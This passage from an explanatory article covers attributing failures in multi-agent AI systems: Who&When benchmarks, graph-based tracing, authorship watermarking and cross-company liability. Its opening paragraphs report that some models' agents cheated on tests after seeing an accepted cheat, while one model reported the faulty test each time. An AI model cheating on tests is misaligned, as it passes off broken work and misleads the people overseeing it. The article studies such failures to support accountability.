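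The calculation used for the merge can also estimate how much of the later cheating the accepted cheat caused. If seeing a cheat never deters an agent from cheating, about 54% of the gpt-5.6-luna agents that cheated after seeing one did so because of it, compared with about 90% for gpt-4.1. The rest would have cheated anyway, and a log cannot show which agents they were.

The same message can also have no effect on a different model. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test in all of them, although the cheat was in the causal past of every report.

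### How well automated attribution works

Controlled experiments and replays are expensive, so researchers have tried having a language model read a failed run and identify the agent responsible. The benchmark Who&When, published in 2025, made this a standard task. It has 184 failed runs, some from systems assembled by an algorithm and others from systems designed by people. People labelled each run with the responsible agent and the decisive step, meaning the earliest error whose correction would have made the run succeed. According to Naagarajan and Streif, the original paper reported accuracies of only 25.5% and 8.8% at identifying the decisive step in the two groups, respectively.

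Scores have since risen. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports 72.3% accuracy in identifying the agent at fault and 52.7% in identifying the step, across all 184 runs. On 300 text runs from a newer benchmark, *Who&When Pro*, it reports 85.4% for the agent, counting only runs with several agents, and 80.3% for the step. *Who&When Pro* replays the start of a successful run exactly and then injects an error. This makes its labels more certain, but injected errors may be easier to spot than natural ones.

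Several recent methods first turn the log into a graph. Deng and colleagues combine links such as the one between a tool request and its result with links that a language model infers, for instance when a calculation uses a figure from an earlier step. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bakish, Dudai and colleagues, 2026) uses one agent to build a graph and another to trace the error back through it, checking the log along the way. Guo and colleagues use a graph to select handoffs of information between steps, then check whether the receiving agent used the information correctly.

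| Method and test set | Step accuracy without a graph | With a graph | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deng and colleagues, all of Who&When | 36.4% | – | 52.7% |
| Bakish and colleagues, algorithm-generated part | 46.4% | 52.0% | 55.2% |
| Guo and colleagues, algorithm-generated part | 50.0% | 51.6% | 54.0% |
| Guo and colleagues, hand-crafted part | 24.1% | 27.6% | 31.0% |
| Guo and colleagues, *Who&When Pro* (Magentic-One system) | 78.7% | 78.4% | 80.9% |

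Graphs helped in most of these tests, but Guo and colleagues got mixed results from dependencies alone. Checking how agents used what they received added 2.4 to 3.4 points on every set the team examined. This fits the birthplace example, where the program was correctly linked to the next agent but that agent misread what it received.

These results provide little evidence about Lamport's relation itself. Its links show which messages arrived, while the graphs in these studies also include a model's judgement of which information each step used. The benchmarks also seldom test concurrency. In Chen and colleagues' benchmark, for example, exactly one component acts at each step. If every step feeds into the next, every earlier step is in the failure's causal past, so happened-before rules out none of them.

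Better logs also improve attribution. Chen and colleagues gave a model 220 failed runs with each agent's inputs and outputs, and it identified the right step 30% of the time. Accuracy fell to 19% without the inputs, and to 17% without either the inputs or the system description. Rerunning the system to test suspected steps raised accuracy from 30.3% to 33.3%. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026) found that a method based on repeated runs identified the step more accurately than the paper's own graph method on the hand-crafted part of Who&When, but at a much higher cost.

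High scores can be misleading because a rule that reads nothing can also achieve them. On the data that Naagarajan and Streif examined, always naming the last step was right between 67% and 96% of the time. Where an agent had given up, the labels put the decisive step at or near the end by convention. Naagarajan and Streif recommend reporting how far a method beats the best rule that reads nothing. By that measure, the methods they tested gained nothing on runs where the agent gave up, though several published systems kept a clear advantage on other data.

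Long runs remain difficult to trace. On Who&When runs of 33 to 130 steps, Deng and colleagues' method found the decisive step only 17.2% of the time. Such tools are useful for deciding which steps to replay first but too unreliable to assign blame on their own.

### When only the final text survives

Sometimes an investigator has no log, only a report pasted into an email. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to recover which agent wrote which passage. A language model chooses each word fragment according to a set of probabilities. The method shifts these probabilities slightly, in a pattern that depends on the agent's secret key. An auditor with all the keys checks which pattern best fits each stretch of text and marks a boundary where the best fit changes.

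With four to six agents, the new method assigned between 82% and 87% of the text to the right agent. OpenAI's gpt-5-mini, given only the text, assigned less than 33% correctly. Nian and colleagues also removed the agents' names from Who&When logs. Ordinary attribution methods then named the responsible agent in at most 4% of cases. They named it in 21% to 25% of cases when the new method had first restored the names, and in 35% to 54% when the logs were intact.

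The method works only if the agents cooperate when they write the text, and heavy rewriting weakens the pattern. It also recovers the order of passages in the document, which may differ from the order of the messages behind them. If C summarises T's test result in its own words, the passage has C's pattern even though the claim came from T. An investigator can therefore start from authorship but still needs the message graph.

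### Liability across companies

Attribution becomes harder when the agents belong to different companies. In a June 2026 post for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, Anita Srinivasan considers an agent from company X that passes work to company Y's agent, which calls company Z's. Harm may come from the interaction even if no single output is at fault. Srinivasan argues that current law mostly assumes a person authorised a particular AI system with an identifiable developer, whereas these agents choose each other during the run.

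California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. It does not specify how several companies involved in the same system should divide the liability. Courts could treat them as joint tortfeasors (parties who share liability for the same harm). But Srinivasan points out that a plaintiff would then need to identify each company's contribution, which requires a record of what passed between the agents at every handoff. Most multi-agent systems do not keep such a record.

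Suppose that in the merge example X runs O, Y runs T and Z runs C. Such a record would then have to connect three logs. X's log shows that O sent the patch, and Z's log shows that C received "passed". Only Y's log shows that T received the patch before sending "passed". If Y loses or withholds its log, a vector clock in Z's record of the merge would still show the link to O, provided Y's software had forwarded O's count accurately.

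Srinivasan wants regulators to require a log entry at every handoff, showing which agent acted, what instructions it received, what it produced and which company built it. A standard for agent identity would let investigators verify which company built the agent. The entries should also include the message identifiers needed to match one company's log to another's.

Even complete handoff records would give a court only a list of candidates. To divide fault in proportion, the court would also need evidence of how each agent's conduct affected the outcome. A replay could provide some, but replaying T requires Y's model, prompts and tools, and Y may be a defendant. Another of Srinivasan's options is to presume that the orchestrating agent's developer bears primary responsibility unless it can show otherwise. That would give the plaintiff one identifiable company to pursue, but in the merge example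 that company would be X, whose agent only sent a patch for testing.
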